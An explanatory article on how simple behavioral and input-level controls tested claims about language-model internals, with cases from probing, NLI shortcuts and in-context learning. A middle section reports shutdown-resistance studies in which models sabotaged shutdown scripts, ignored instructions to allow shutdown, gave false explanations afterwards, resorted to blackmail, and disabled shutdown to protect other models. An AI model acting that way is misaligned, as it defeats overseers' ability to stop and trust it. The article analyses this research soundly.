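# Cheap behavioral controls that overturned mechanistic claims in interpretability

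## What a claim about a model's internals says, and how changing the input can test it

Interpretability is the part of AI research that tries to explain why a model behaves as it does, usually by examining the numbers inside it. A mechanistic claim is any statement that a model behaves in some way because of a particular internal state, feature, component or algorithm. For example, researchers have attributed behavior to a drive, a stored concept, or some access the model has to its own states. Researchers have overturned several such claims, or removed much of their support, without looking inside the model. They used input-level controls, which either change only the text or question the model receives or give a rival method nothing except that text.

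### Clever Hans

The classic example is Clever Hans, a horse in Berlin that answered questions by tapping a hoof. In the early 1900s his owner, Mr. von Osten, and many spectators believed that he could read, count and do sums. In 1907 the psychologist Oskar Pfungst reported a simple test of that belief in *Clever Hans*. He had people ask the horse the same questions both when the questioner knew the answer and when nobody present did.

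To test reading, the experimenters showed Hans cards with numerals. When the questioner knew the number, Hans tapped it correctly in 98% of 42 trials. When only the horse could see the card, he was right in 8% of 49. For addition, von Osten whispered one number in the horse's ear and Pfungst whispered another, so that only Hans could know the total. Hans got 3 of 31 sums right. When the experimenters repeated the same sums after learning the totals, he got 29 right.

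Pfungst alternated the two conditions so that nobody could blame the failures on a tired or stubborn horse. The trials with an informed questioner also served as a positive control, a test on a case where the effect is known to exist, to show that the method could detect it. These trials showed that Hans was able to tap out numbers that day.

The failures did not show what Hans was relying on, so Pfungst fitted him with large blinders. Hans answered correctly in 89% of trials when he could see the questioner and in 6% when he certainly could not. Pfungst then watched the questioners and found that they leaned forward slightly after asking, which started the tapping, and jerked their heads up very slightly at the right count, which stopped it. Anyone who made these movements on purpose could make Hans tap any number they chose.

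A control that only partly blocks a cue can make a false claim seem to pass the test, as nearly happened in an earlier round with smaller blinders. In 39 of 108 trials the observers could not tell whether Hans had peeked, and he was right in 72% of those. Von Osten counted them as trials in which Hans could not see the questioner. On that count Hans was right about half the time when his view was supposedly blocked, so the visual explanation looked wrong.

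### Basic terms

Claims about language models need a little more vocabulary. Restaurant reviews will do as an example throughout.

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and passes them through a stack of layers. At each layer, it computes a long list of numbers, called activations, for each token. In the review "the soup was cold", the token "cold" has one list at the first layer, another at the second, and so on.

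The residual stream is the vector that passes from layer to layer. In their survey of the field, *Understanding AI from the Inside*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) write it as the sum of the token's starting vector and everything the layers so far have added.

A contrastive set is two groups of texts that should differ in one property, such as 200 complaints and 200 compliments. Researchers use it to find a direction or feature for that property.

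A probe is a simple classifier, usually linear, trained to predict a property from a model's activations. After training on the 400 reviews, it would take the activations for "cold" and output "complaint". High accuracy shows that a classifier can extract the information, but Barez and colleagues point out that the model's later layers may never use it.

Steering means adding a chosen vector to a model's activations while it runs. A common recipe takes the average activation for complaints, subtracts the average for compliments, and adds some multiple of the difference:

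h′ = h + α(average for complaints − average for compliments)

Here h is the original activation and α sets the strength. A model under this treatment might describe a pleasant dinner sourly.

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a second network that learns to rewrite a model's activations as a sum of a few directions from a large set. Each direction is called a feature, and a person or another model usually labels it after reading the texts where it is most active. If a feature is most active on texts about cold soup, slow waiters and wrong bills, someone will probably label it "complaints".

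All of these tools pick up whatever separates the texts, which may not be the property the researcher meant to study. Suppose most of the 200 complaints mention waiting and most of the compliments mention dessert. A probe could then score well just by detecting mentions of waiting. Waiting would be a confound, which is something that varies with the property under study and could produce the same result. Barez and colleagues include a search for confounds in their checks for both probes and steering vectors.

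### The logic of the test

A mechanistic claim predicts where a behavior or signal should appear and where it shouldn't. On ordinary texts, a simpler explanation mostly predicts the same things, so collecting more ordinary texts doesn't help tell them apart. An input-level control is an input for which their predictions differ.

A handful of new reviews can test the complaint probe. Some are compliments that mention waiting ("an hour in line and worth every minute"), and others are complaints about a dry cake. A probe for complaints should score the compliments low and the cake reviews high, while a probe for waiting should do the opposite.

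There are three ways this can come out.

- The control refutes the claim if the claim required one result and the experiment gave another. If Hans could add, he should have got the sums right when nobody else knew them. How much falls depends on the wording: Pfungst's numbers are fatal to "Hans can add" and leave "Hans learned something from his training" untouched, since he had evidently learned to watch people very closely.
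- The control weakens the claim if a rival explains the same data and nothing yet shows which of the two is at work. Suppose that simply counting the word "waited" sorts the 400 reviews as well as the probe does. The probe might still be reading complaints. But its accuracy is no longer evidence that it does, and whoever makes the claim owes another experiment.
- The claim survives if its prediction holds where the rival's fails. Juliane Kaminski and colleagues tested Rico, a border collie whose owners said he understood more than 200 words. They kept the owner in a different room from the objects, so that no glance could guide the dog, and Rico still fetched the right one 37 times out of 40.

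When a claim survives a control, that rules out only the rival explanations the control tested. Rico's score rules out the trick that Hans used, but it is much weaker evidence about what a word is to a dog. Two models can also produce the same outputs through quite different computations, as Barez and colleagues stress, so a control on the input is better at ruling out a wrong mechanism than at identifying the right one.

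### Earlier cases in language research

Language researchers met this problem some years before most current tools existed. One of their standard tests of understanding was natural language inference, in which a system is given two sentences, a premise and a hypothesis, and decides whether the premise implies the hypothesis, contradicts it, or does neither.

A classifier that receives only the hypothesis should do no better than guessing, because the question makes no sense without the premise. But in *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data*, Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2018) found that an off-the-shelf text classifier given only the hypothesis got 67% of items right on SNLI, a dataset of about 570,000 pairs. Always choosing the most common answer gets 34.3%. On MultiNLI, which draws on more varied sources, the classifier scored 52 to 54% against a baseline of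 about 35%. *Hypothesis Only Baselines in Natural Language Inference* (2018) applied a similar check to ten datasets and argued that interesting inference should depend on both the premise and the hypothesis.

The hypotheses leaked the labels because of how crowd workers wrote them. For each premise, workers had to write one sentence that followed from it, one that might be true and one that was false. Many took shortcuts, adding "not" or "nobody" to make a contradiction and replacing "dog" with "animal" to make a sentence that safely followed. A classifier could learn these word patterns and predict the label without inferring anything from the premise.

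To test how far this result applied to full systems, which received both sentences, Gururangan and colleagues divided the test items into those the hypothesis-only classifier got right (easy) and those it got wrong (hard). The best of three leading systems scored 93.4% on the easy SNLI items and 72.7% on the hard ones. They concluded that such systems rely heavily on the shortcuts. They may well be right, but a system that scores 72.7% on the hard items is also doing something the hypothesis-only classifier does not.

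Srikanth and Rudinger (2022), in *Partial-input baselines show that NLI models can ignore context, but they don't*, tested whether models ignore the premise. They took items that a shortcut classifier had answered correctly and rewrote the premise so that the right answer changed, leaving the hypothesis as it was. A model that ignored the premise would give its old answer and be wrong. RoBERTa, a language model they had trained on both sentences, scored between 76 and 90% on five of the six kinds of change to SNLI items, but only 42% on the sixth, where the edit turned a neutral pair into an implication. The hypothesis-only result therefore weakened the claim that models trained on this data use both sentences, but did not refute it.

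A different shortcut did far more damage. McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen (2019), in *Right for the Wrong Reasons*, suspected that models assume a premise implies any hypothesis made up entirely of words from the premise. "The judge was paid by the actor" does imply "The actor paid the judge", but "The actor was paid by the judge" doesn't, even though it contains the same words. In the MultiNLI training data, 2,158 examples supported the rule and only 261 contradicted it, so training did little to push a model toward a better rule.

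The HANS test set contains thousands of sentence pairs on which the word-overlap rule and real inference give different answers. Four models with high scores on the ordinary test mostly scored below 10% on those pairs, where chance is 50%. BERT, the strongest of the four, scored 0% when the hypothesis swapped the subject and object. The word-overlap rule uses both sentences, so a model could pass Srikanth and Rudinger's test and still fail HANS.

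Suppose a probe reads parts of speech from a model's activations with 97% accuracy. The model may represent parts of speech, or the probe may have memorized which words are usually nouns. To separate these possibilities, Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, gave each distinct word a random part of speech and kept it the same in every sentence. "Dog" might always be labeled a preposition, for example. A probe can learn such labels only by memorizing them word by word. Hewitt and Liang call predicting these random labels a control task, and they define selectivity as accuracy on the real labels minus accuracy on the random ones.

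| Probe on ELMo, a 2018 language model | Real labels | Random labels | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |

The two probes are about equally accurate on the real labels, but the one with a hidden layer can also memorize random labels, so its 97.3% is weak evidence about ELMo. Probes on ELMo's first layer were slightly more accurate than probes on its second (97.2% against 96.6%) but less selective (26.0 against 31.4). Hewitt and Liang suggest that the first layer may just make it easier to identify words.

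A control task changes the probe's labels and leaves the text alone, so it is not strictly an input-level control. The reasoning is the same, though, and its assumptions need the same care. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) introduced a probe that scored 74.48% on random labels, which would make it the least selective of those compared, but other experiments in the paper suggested the opposite. The paper attributes the conflict to the assumption that activations hold no information about the random labels, and that success on them must therefore come from the probe alone.

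Researchers still use the method and adapt it to the confound they are worried about. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) trained probes to predict which internal states from a model's written reasoning would recover the right answer when copied into another run. States from early in the reasoning worked more often, so a probe might have been detecting only position. The control shuffled the labels among states at the same position. All 50 probes in the main analysis outperformed this control, so position alone did not explain their performance.

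### What "cheap" means

Most input-level controls need only new prompts and an afternoon of computing. Barez and colleagues describe behavioral tests in general as fast and light on resources, because they require only running the model and comparing its outputs with reference answers. Analyzing a model's internals takes more computing and more complicated experiments, and each round is slower.

Some of these tests still take much more work than others. The hypothesis-only test on SNLI needed an off-the-shelf classifier and an existing dataset. Srikanth and Rudinger edited 600 examples by hand. One of them wrote each edit, and the other labeled the new pair without seeing the intended answer. This is tedious but requires no access to the model's activations.

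## Resistance to shutdown: a drive for self-preservation or unclear instructions

In 2025 Palisade Research, a group that studies how people might lose control of AI systems, found that some language models interfered with attempts to turn them off. One explanation was that the models had a drive for self-preservation and might favor staying on even when nobody had given them a reason to. This is a mechanistic claim, but people inferred it from the models' behavior, not from their activations.

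### The Palisade experiments

Each run took place on a simulated computer, which the model operated by typing commands. The model had to solve a short series of easy math problems, requesting them one at a time. After the third problem, a message warned that the next request would shut down the machine. The model could make the request and leave its task unfinished, or it could interfere with the shutdown. Models that interfered usually changed or disabled the small program that carried out the shutdown, then continued with the problems.

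OpenAI's o3 sabotaged the shutdown in 79 of the first 100 runs. Palisade then added a line asking the model to allow the shutdown. TechRepublic's *These AI Models From OpenAI Defy Shutdown Commands, Sabotage Scripts* reports that o3 interfered in 7 of 100 runs with that line. Two other OpenAI models also interfered with the line included, codex-mini in 12 runs and o4-mini in 1. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Pro always complied when the prompt contained the line, and Grok 3 and two Claude 4 models never resisted with or without it.

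One sentence in the prompt had removed about nine tenths of o3's resistance, so the wording mattered a lot. But in the runs where models still resisted, they were disobeying a direct request.

Palisade could not read o3's reasoning because OpenAI does not release it, so the researchers asked models afterwards to explain their behavior. Many answers included an admission of sabotage and gave the need to finish the task as the reason. Some explanations were false. One was that the model had followed instructions to override the shutdown, when its instructions had been the opposite.

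Palisade Research raised self-preservation as another hypothesis and tested it with two changes to the prompt:

- The researchers asked the model to allow "the machine" to shut down, instead of "yourself". Resistance fell in o3 but not in the other models.
- They warned the model that the computer held its only copy and that after a shutdown "you will never run again". Resistance rose substantially in every model they tried.

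The second result is the best evidence for self-preservation in these experiments. Palisade was cautious about it because the warning was particularly unrealistic and the models had probably realized that the situation was fictional.

Press coverage was less careful. Live Science's *AI models refuse to shut themselves down when prompted* attributed to Palisade the claim that chatbots may be developing their own "survival drive". Landymore put the claim in a headline, *Research Paper Finds That Top AI Systems Are Developing a "Survival Drive"*.

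### Stating which instruction comes first

In *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?* (2025), Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind's interpretability team looked for a more ordinary explanation. They rebuilt Palisade's environment from its published transcripts, ran Gemini 2.5 Pro in it, and read the reasoning the model wrote before acting, rather than examining its activations.

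In the cases where Gemini resisted shutdown despite being told in advance to comply, its reasoning always mentioned a need to complete the main task, or at least to save its progress. By then it had solved several math problems but hadn't submitted any answers. This suggested that, rather than trying to preserve itself, Gemini had received conflicting instructions from the user and was putting the math first.

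If so, telling Gemini which instruction mattered more should remove the resistance. The researchers tested this by changing the first message and running each version 1,000 times.

| What Gemini 2.5 Pro was facing | Runs in which it complied |
|---|---|
| Math problems, then a shutdown warning it had no notice of | 7% |
| The same, with advance notice that a shutdown message may come and that it must comply | 84% |
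| A statement that allowing shutdown takes precedence over all other instructions | 100% |
| The same statement, plus news that a newer model will replace it and that it will be wiped | 100% |
| The original instructions, but with the shutdown after it has submitted its answers | 100% |

They also ran o3 and o4-mini under the last three conditions, 500 times each, and neither model resisted.

The 7% in the first row is less alarming than it looks because Google DeepMind counted a run as compliant only if Gemini requested the next problem immediately. Attempts to submit early or save its results, which were among Gemini's most common responses, counted as failures. Palisade counted only successful sabotage, so Gemini's 93% failure rate is not comparable with o3's 79% sabotage rate.

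Besides changing the order of priority, the message used for the third row told Gemini to keep requesting problems. The researchers added this because they had noticed that Gemini sometimes did nothing, apparently taking this to be the way to accept a shutdown. The increase from 84% to 100% may therefore be partly due to clearer instructions on how to comply.

Unlike the other controls, the one in the last row removes the conflict between the instructions instead of resolving it, because the shutdown comes after the model has finished its work. A model that strongly valued staying on for its own sake should resist this shutdown as well as one during its work, but none of the three models resisted it.

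Gemini's reasoning also included doubts about whether the shutdown message was part of the real challenge. These appeared in 33% of the failed runs in the original version and 89% of those with advance notice. The researchers had a language model classify the reasoning and checked a sample by hand. People may behave quite differently in a game than when they think they are about to die, so this is a further reason not to attribute the result to a drive for self-preservation.

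Even with no failures in 1,000 runs, the true failure rate could be as high as about 0.3%. Google DeepMind acknowledged that more runs might reveal some resistance even with the clear instructions, and that resistance could return in a modified environment. It concluded only that behavior in this environment depends so heavily on the wording that the environment gives little evidence of self-preservation as an end in itself. The researchers thought the results pointed to a risk of accidents, in which an agent does harm that neither it nor its user intended.

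A small replication using Palisade's code supported the result. BlueDot, which runs AI safety courses, published a one-week project from December 2025 in which a participant tested o4-mini using Palisade's measure of sabotage. The model interfered with shutdown in about 15% of 100 runs with Palisade's instructions (Palisade had found 23.4% in a larger sample) and in none with instructions modeled on Google DeepMind's.

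### What remained under explicit instructions

Palisade Research had also tried clarifying its prompts, with less success. The mildest version asked the model to allow the shutdown "even if you have not completed the task". The strictest put the key words in capitals and added, "This should take priority over literally any other instruction." Clearer wording helped, but Palisade found that OpenAI's reasoning models still often disabled the shutdown.

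Schlatter, Weinstein-Raun and Ladish (2026) present Palisade's case most fully in a journal paper, *Incomplete Tasks Induce Shutdown Resistance in Some Frontier LLMs*, which covers more than 100,000 trials on thirteen models. Some models interfered with shutdown up to 97% of the time despite an explicit instruction not to (95% confidence interval 96 to 98%). According to Ukranews' *Grok is the most stubborn. AI sabotages shutdown to complete tasks*, eight of the thirteen interfered at least once in 1,000 attempts when they were not instructed to allow shutdown, and six still resisted when they were.

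Resistance varied widely between models, and the 97% rate was for Grok 4. In tests with the stronger wording, Landymore reports that o3 resisted shutdown 23% of the time, while GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro showed no meaningful resistance.

Schlatter and colleagues found that models were consistently less likely to obey an instruction to allow shutdown when it was in the system prompt than when it was in the user's message. An application's developer writes the system prompt, which sets the general rules and comes before the user's messages. The result is surprising because OpenAI trains its models to put the developer's instructions above the user's, so the instruction should carry more weight in the system prompt.

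| Model | Interfered, instruction in user's message | Interfered, instruction in system prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Grok 4 | 72% | 97% |
| codex-mini | 12% | 47% |
| o4-mini | 1% | 23.4% |

These figures come from several rounds of experiments, and Palisade made other small changes to the setup between rounds. For codex-mini and o4-mini, the system-prompt version also added the words about an unfinished task, which should have made the models more likely to obey.

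With no shutdown instruction, Grok 4 resisted shutdown 92.6% of the time. Landymore describes the rise from 93% to 97% as Grok resisting more when told to turn itself off, but the figures in Ukranews suggest that the rise depended on where the instruction was placed. When the instruction was in the user's message, Grok's rate fell to 72%.

Palisade Research could not explain this effect, but the effect helped test one of the reasons models had given for resisting. When the shutdown instruction was in the user's message, models often said they were ignoring it because the developer's instructions outranked the user's. If that had been the real reason, moving the instruction to the developer's prompt should have reduced the resistance. The move increased resistance instead, so Palisade concluded that the models had probably made up the reason afterwards.

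The effect is also hard to explain by unclear instructions, because giving an instruction higher rank should make its priority clearer. Google DeepMind ran Palisade's clarified prompts in its own environment and confirmed that they worked less well than its own prompts. The researchers took this as more evidence that models are very sensitive to wording, perhaps overly so. That seems right, but it makes "ambiguity" a rather imprecise name for the cause. Palisade's strictest prompt could hardly be clearer about priority, but it does not specify which action counts as allowing the shutdown. Google DeepMind's prompt did, which may explain part of the difference.

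Google DeepMind also tested its wording on only three models. They didn't include Grok 4, the most resistant of the thirteen models Palisade tested, so the results can't explain Grok 4's 97% resistance rate. In February 2026, Palisade Research reported shutdown resistance in a model that controlled a robot. Explicit instructions again reduced the behavior in simulated trials but didn't eliminate it.

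By this time Palisade's team thought a drive to complete the assigned task was a more likely mechanism than a survival drive, ScienceAlert reported. Jeffrey Ladish, Palisade's director, took the same view in an interview for The Cognitive Revolution's *All Compute Is Food*. The two groups still disagreed about how much clear instructions help.

### Narrow and general instrumental reasoning

A model might resist shutdown without valuing its own survival. Staying on is useful for almost any goal, since a model can't pursue a goal once it is off. AI safety researchers call such steps convergent instrumental goals, and have long predicted that capable systems would pursue them. Slashdot's *AI Models May Be Developing Their Own 'Survival Drive', Researchers Say* (2025) quotes former OpenAI employee Steven Adler, who expects a survival drive by default for this reason.

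In the comments under Google DeepMind's post, one reader argued that clarifying the prompt did not address what was interesting about the experiments. The reader thought the model had noticed that avoiding shutdown would help with its task, but gave priority to explicit instructions once it had them. The reader added that developers could probably fix each bad behavior with clearer instructions, but would have to anticipate each one. The reader also expected this kind of reasoning to get stronger as companies train models on longer tasks.

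One of the researchers replied with a distinction:

- Narrow instrumental reasoning starts from the task at hand. Someone has asked the model to solve these problems, a shutdown would stop it, and so it avoids the shutdown.
- General instrumental reasoning would be a lasting effect of training. The model would tend to preserve itself whenever it had the choice, even if instructions could override the tendency.

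The researcher thought that narrow reasoning and ordinary instruction-following explained everything in the data. A general tendency might also exist, but this case gave no evidence for it.

The reader did not accept that a drive for self-preservation was really different from reasoning that staying on would help with a task. A model with no lasting wish to survive can still reach that conclusion anew in each conversation. If it does so for enough tasks, the result is about as dangerous as a lasting drive.

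They largely agree about what the models did, but in practice they differ over whether people can control the models' goals. If a model takes its goal from the prompt, its developer can add an instruction that shutdown always comes first. The researcher found such a goal much less worrying than one the model brings to every conversation. The reader worries about the instructions that nobody thinks to add. The experiments can't settle this, because Google DeepMind wrote its instruction after seeing exactly how Gemini failed.

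Google DeepMind's control greatly weakened the case that the model pursued survival as an end in itself, at least in this environment. It left mostly intact the case that the model pursued survival as a means to finishing a task. Musheno takes a similar view in *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, which says it remains unproven that models can develop stable objectives that make undermining human control an enduring goal.

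### Telling the explanations apart

Three explanations remain, and people often run them together:

- **No drive.** Nothing in the model favors staying on, even as a means. It misunderstands what the user wants, or treats the warning as part of a puzzle.
- **Task completion only.** The model avoids shutdown because its work is unfinished, and for no other reason.
- **A weak drive that instructions override.** The model has some preference for staying on apart from its current task, but a clear instruction outweighs it.

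All three predict full compliance once the instructions are clear enough, so more runs with Google DeepMind's best prompt would not help much.

The same problem affects its test with the wiped and replaced model. Compliance had already reached 100%, so a weak drive could have become somewhat stronger without changing a single run. Palisade gave its warning about never running again under instructions that left room for resistance, and resistance rose. A weak drive would produce this pattern, but so would a model that reads a melodramatic warning as a cue to act out a story.

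A better experiment would keep the instructions vague enough that models comply perhaps half the time, then separately vary whether the shutdown ruins the task and whether it ends the model. To protect the task, the computer could save the answers automatically, or another copy of the model could finish the problems. If the model resists only to finish the task, resistance should fall when the work is safe, whatever happens to the model. If it has a weak drive for self-preservation, some resistance should remain whenever the shutdown would end the model. If it is confused or treating the scenario as a puzzle, saving its answers should make little difference.

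The warning "this is the only copy of you" needs its own control, such as an equally dramatic warning about losing something else. If "this is the only copy of the user's photographs" raises resistance as much, the dramatic wording is probably the cause.

Some evidence from other settings counts against task completion as a full explanation. Fortune (2026) describes experiments in which Anthropic let 16 models send emails and read sensitive data, and some used blackmail. In one version, Anthropic gave the models no goal and told them that their replacement would have the same priorities, yet most still resorted to blackmail. Anthropic could not tell how much of this came from each of three possible causes: a desire for self-preservation, bad reasoning about the company's interests, and suspicion of the setup.

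Fortune also reports a 2026 study in which models disobeyed instructions and disabled shutdown to protect other models. Their assigned task led to the other model's shutdown, so a drive to finish the task doesn't explain why they prevented it. This doesn't show that the resistance in Palisade's math problems had the same cause. The simplest explanation there is still that the task was unfinished.

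As a positive control, researchers could also train a model to have a mild preference for staying on and put it through the same tests. If that model also complied every time under Google DeepMind's clear instructions, then Gemini's perfect compliance would be very little evidence against a weak drive for self-preservation.

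## Learning from examples in the prompt: gradient descent and the order of the examples

A language model can pick up a task from a few examples in its prompt. If the prompt contains sixteen restaurant reviews, each followed by "positive" or "negative", and then a seventeenth with no label, the model will usually label it correctly. Researchers call this in-context learning. It is puzzling because the model's weights, the numbers set during training, stay the same.

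Ordinary learning in a neural network changes the weights, usually by gradient descent. Gradient descent measures the network's error on some examples, calculates how the error would change if each weight moved slightly, and moves every weight a small step in the direction that reduces the error. Finetuning is more training of this kind on an already trained model.

In December 2022 two groups proposed that in-context learning is gradient descent as well, and that it happens inside the forward pass, the single run of computation from prompt to answer. Von Oswald, Niklasson and colleagues (2022) argued this for small transformers, the type of network behind most language models, in *Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent*. They suspected that language models learn from their prompts similarly. Dai, Sun and colleagues (2022) made the claim directly about pretrained language models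 in *Why Can GPT Learn In-Context?* and described in-context learning as implicit finetuning. This is a mechanistic claim about an algorithm, precise enough to check by hand.

### One step of gradient descent, done by attention

The simplest case has a single weight, w, and the task is to fit y = wx to some examples. The loss, which measures the total error, is

L(w) = ½ Σ (wxᵢ − yᵢ)²

Its gradient is Σ (wxᵢ − yᵢ)xᵢ. One step from a starting weight w₀, with step size η, therefore gives

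w₁ = w₀ + η Σ (yᵢ − w₀xᵢ)xᵢ

Multiplying by a new input x* gives the prediction for it:

w₁x* = w₀x* + Σ η(yᵢ − w₀xᵢ) · (xᵢx*)

Attention is the part of a transformer layer that carries information from one token to another. Each example supplies a key and a value, and the new input supplies a query. Multiplying the query by an example's key gives the weight for that example, and the layer adds up the values with those weights. In linear attention the result is simply

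output = Σ valueᵢ · (keyᵢ · query)

If the key is xᵢ, the query is x* and the value is η(yᵢ − w₀xᵢ), this sum equals the correction that gradient descent made to the prediction. One linear attention layer with the right weights therefore gives the same answer as one step of gradient descent. Von Oswald and colleagues proved this for inputs of any dimension. They averaged the loss over the examples instead of summing it, which only rescales the step size.

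Suppose the examples are x = 1, y = 2 and x = 2, y = 5, with a starting weight of 0 and a step size of 0.1. Gradient descent gives a weight of 0.1 × (2×1 + 5×2) = 1.2, so it predicts 3.6 for a new input of 3. In the attention layer, the values are 0.2 and 0.5 and the products of key and query are 3 and 6. The output is 0.2×3 + 0.5×6, which is also 3.6.

Ordinary transformers use softmax attention, which converts the products into positive weights that add up to one. Both groups dropped this step to get an exact result.

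### The evidence in 2022

The derivation shows that suitable weights exist, but not that training finds them. Von Oswald and colleagues therefore trained a single linear attention layer on a stream of random regression problems, usually with ten examples each, and compared it with one step of gradient descent on 10,000 new problems. The two made almost the same predictions. On inputs outside the training range, both soon got worse, to the same degree. After a simple rescaling, the trained weights matched the ones in the derivation.

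This is strong evidence for that small model, since the researchers checked its weights as well as its answers. Deeper models beat plain gradient descent, but a variant that also transforms the inputs at each step described these models well. The match was worse with softmax attention. Von Oswald and colleagues expected their results to explain only a limited part of in-context learning.

Dai and colleagues studied two ordinary language models, with 1.3 and 2.7 billion weights. On six text-classification datasets, they put up to 32 examples in a model's prompt and separately finetuned a copy of the model on the same examples. They then compared the effects:

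- With examples in the prompt, the models got right more than 85% of the items that finetuning had newly corrected.
- Both methods changed the outputs of the attention layers in somewhat similar directions. On a scale where 1 means the same direction and 0 means unrelated, the average was 0.19 for the smaller model and 0.23 for the larger. Random changes scored about 0.
- The models' attention weights under in-context learning resembled those after finetuning more than those before it (0.44 against 0.34 in the smaller model).

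The first result is weak evidence. On SST2, a sentiment dataset, the smaller model got 92.7% of all items right with examples in its prompt, so it would probably get most of the items that the finetuned copy got right, whatever method it used. The finetuned copy got only 73.9% right, which is a large gap if the two methods are versions of the same procedure.

### Why order is a test

A full-batch step of gradient descent adds up the contributions of all the examples before changing the weight, so their order can't matter. Updating the weight after each example instead can make the result depend on order, because the first example changes the weight used to compute the second update.

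In the worked case, starting with x = 1, y = 2 moves the weight from 0 to 0.2. The error on the second example is then 5 − 0.4 = 4.6, which adds 0.1 × 4.6 × 2 = 0.92, for a final weight of 1.12. In the reverse order, the first update moves the weight from 0 to 1.0 and the second adds 0.1, for a final weight of 1.1.

| Procedure | x = 1 first | x = 2 first |
|---|---|---|
| One full-batch step | 1.2 | 1.2 |
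| One example at a time | 1.12 | 1.10 |

Shuffling the examples in a prompt is a very easy control to run, and it changes only the input. If a model's answers depend on the order, it isn't running full-batch gradient descent on those examples.

In *Do pretrained Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent?*, Shen, Mishra and Khashabi (2023) tested LLaMA-7B, a language model with 7 billion weights, on AGNews, a dataset of news stories to sort by topic. They put the same eight examples in ten different orders and measured how much the model's output probabilities varied. They repeated this with copies of the model finetuned with gradient descent and with two common variants, SGD and Adam, which can update after a few examples at a time.

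In-context learning was much more sensitive to the order of the examples than any of the finetuning methods. The same pattern appeared in GPT-J and Qwen-7B. This rules out an exact equivalence with full-batch gradient descent, in which order should have no effect.

The comparison with SGD and Adam is weaker evidence. Finetuning ran for up to 200 passes through the examples, with measurements every 20 passes, and its sensitivity to order fell as training went on. An algorithm inside a forward pass would more plausibly go through the examples once or a few times. Dai and colleagues had finetuned their models for a single pass, one example at a time, in the same order as the prompt.

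### Differences in the output

Shen and colleagues also compared what LLaMA-7B produced after the two kinds of learning. They used AGNews, SST2 and two sentence-inference datasets, with one, two, four or eight examples. They finetuned the whole model and, separately, only part of one layer, because von Oswald's derivation describes a small model hidden inside the transformer. Nobody knows where in LLaMA such a model would be, so they chose likely places.

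In-context learning was usually more accurate than finetuning and improved faster with more examples. Finetuning on eight examples gave 42% accuracy on AGNews and 49% on SST2. Finetuning on 512 examples gave 69% and 75%, which the researchers considered comparable to in-context learning with far fewer examples.

They then compared the model's ten most probable tokens across runs. These overlapped less between in-context learning and finetuning than between two in-context runs with the examples in different orders. But most pairs of finetuned copies with different learning rates and amounts of training also overlapped little. So low overlap can't show that two runs used different algorithms, though it does show that in-context learning didn't reproduce any of the finetuning runs they tried.

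Shen and colleagues also objected that, in a model the size of LLaMA, the hand-built weights would require key and query matrices that are more than 99.99% zeros. The real matrices are far less sparse. But von Oswald and colleagues had pointed out that other weights can implement the same algorithm, so the objection counts more against one implementation than against the algorithm.

The researchers concluded that the equivalence between in-context learning and gradient descent was still an open hypothesis. They had tested a very strong version of it, that the two are equivalent for every pretrained transformer and every well-defined task, and they acknowledged that this version might be too strong.

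### Two replies

One reply is that the order test assumes the wrong kind of gradient descent. Most language models use causal attention, in which each token can draw only on itself and earlier tokens. Later examples can therefore use earlier ones but not the reverse, which looks much more like updating on one example at a time.

Ding, Levinboim and colleagues (2023) mathematically analyzed stacks of linear attention layers in *CausalLM is not optimal for in-context learning*. With full attention, where all the examples can attend to each other, each layer performs one step of full-batch gradient descent. With causal attention, each position in the prompt has its own implicit weight, fitted only to the examples up to that point. As the number of layers grows, these weights approach the successive results of online gradient descent, which updates after each example.

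Their formulas give the following weights for the two examples above, again with a step size of 0.1:

| Layers | Full attention, either order | Causal attention, x = 1 first | Causal attention, x = 2 first |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.2 | 1.2 | 1.2 |
| 2 | 1.8 | 1.90 | 1.88 |
| Very many | 2.4 | 2.5 | 2.0 |

The order of the examples matters only from the second layer onward, because in a single layer the new input can still draw on every example equally. With very many layers, the causal model fits whichever example came last instead of reaching 2.4, the compromise that fits both best.

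A model that ran gradient descent through causal attention could therefore be very sensitive to order. The order test refutes the full-batch version but not the sequential one. Testing the sequential version would require a more specific prediction, such as which order should give which answer and how large the difference should be.

The other reply is that the derivations were about models trained on the task. Von Oswald's small transformers were trained only on regression problems, and their weights matched the derivation, a result that LLaMA's behavior can't refute. Shen and colleagues accepted that transformers can simulate gradient descent, but denied that this shows what happens in a model trained on ordinary text.

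*In-context Learning and Gradient Descent Revisited* (Deutch, Magar and colleagues, 2023) added that the two original papers used "gradient descent" for different things. Von Oswald and colleagues meant descent on a small linear model that the transformer represents internally. Dai and colleagues meant descent on the transformer's own weights. This is a much bigger claim, and the gradients involved are much more complicated. Dai and colleagues' evidence was the similarity scores, so Deutch and colleagues examined those.

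### The same scores from untrained models

A model with random weights can't learn from examples in its prompt. If it gets the same similarity scores as a trained model, the scores can't be evidence of a learning algorithm that the trained model acquired. This control changes the model instead of the text, but it takes about as little compute as the order test. The whole project took the equivalent of 12 hours on one graphics processor.

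Deutch and colleagues first found a fault in the score for attention outputs. Dai and colleagues had rescaled the outputs to a standard length before subtracting them, which can make unrelated changes look similar. Two large random changes can score 0.25 this way, more than the averages Dai and colleagues reported. Without the rescaling, the average for the 1.3-billion-weight model fell from 0.187 to 0.102.

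They also changed the score for attention weights so that it compared the changes made by the two kinds of learning. The original had compared the weights themselves, so much of the similarity could come from what the model already did without examples. These are the corrected scores for the trained model and a completely untrained one:

| Dataset | Attention outputs, trained | Attention outputs, untrained | Attention weights, trained | Attention weights, untrained |
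|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST2 | 0.05 | 0.09 | 0.15 | 0.11 |
| SST5 | 0.04 | 0.07 | 0.31 | 0.05 |
| MR | 0.17 | 0.18 | 0.14 | 0.16 |
| Subj | 0.06 | 0.06 | 0.25 | 0.17 |
| CB | 0.11 | 0.04 | 0.25 | 0.26 |

For attention outputs, the untrained model did about as well as the trained one. The results for attention weights were mixed, and the trained model scored far higher on SST5. Deutch and colleagues wrote in summary that untrained models score at least as well as trained ones, which is fair for the outputs but too strong for the weights.

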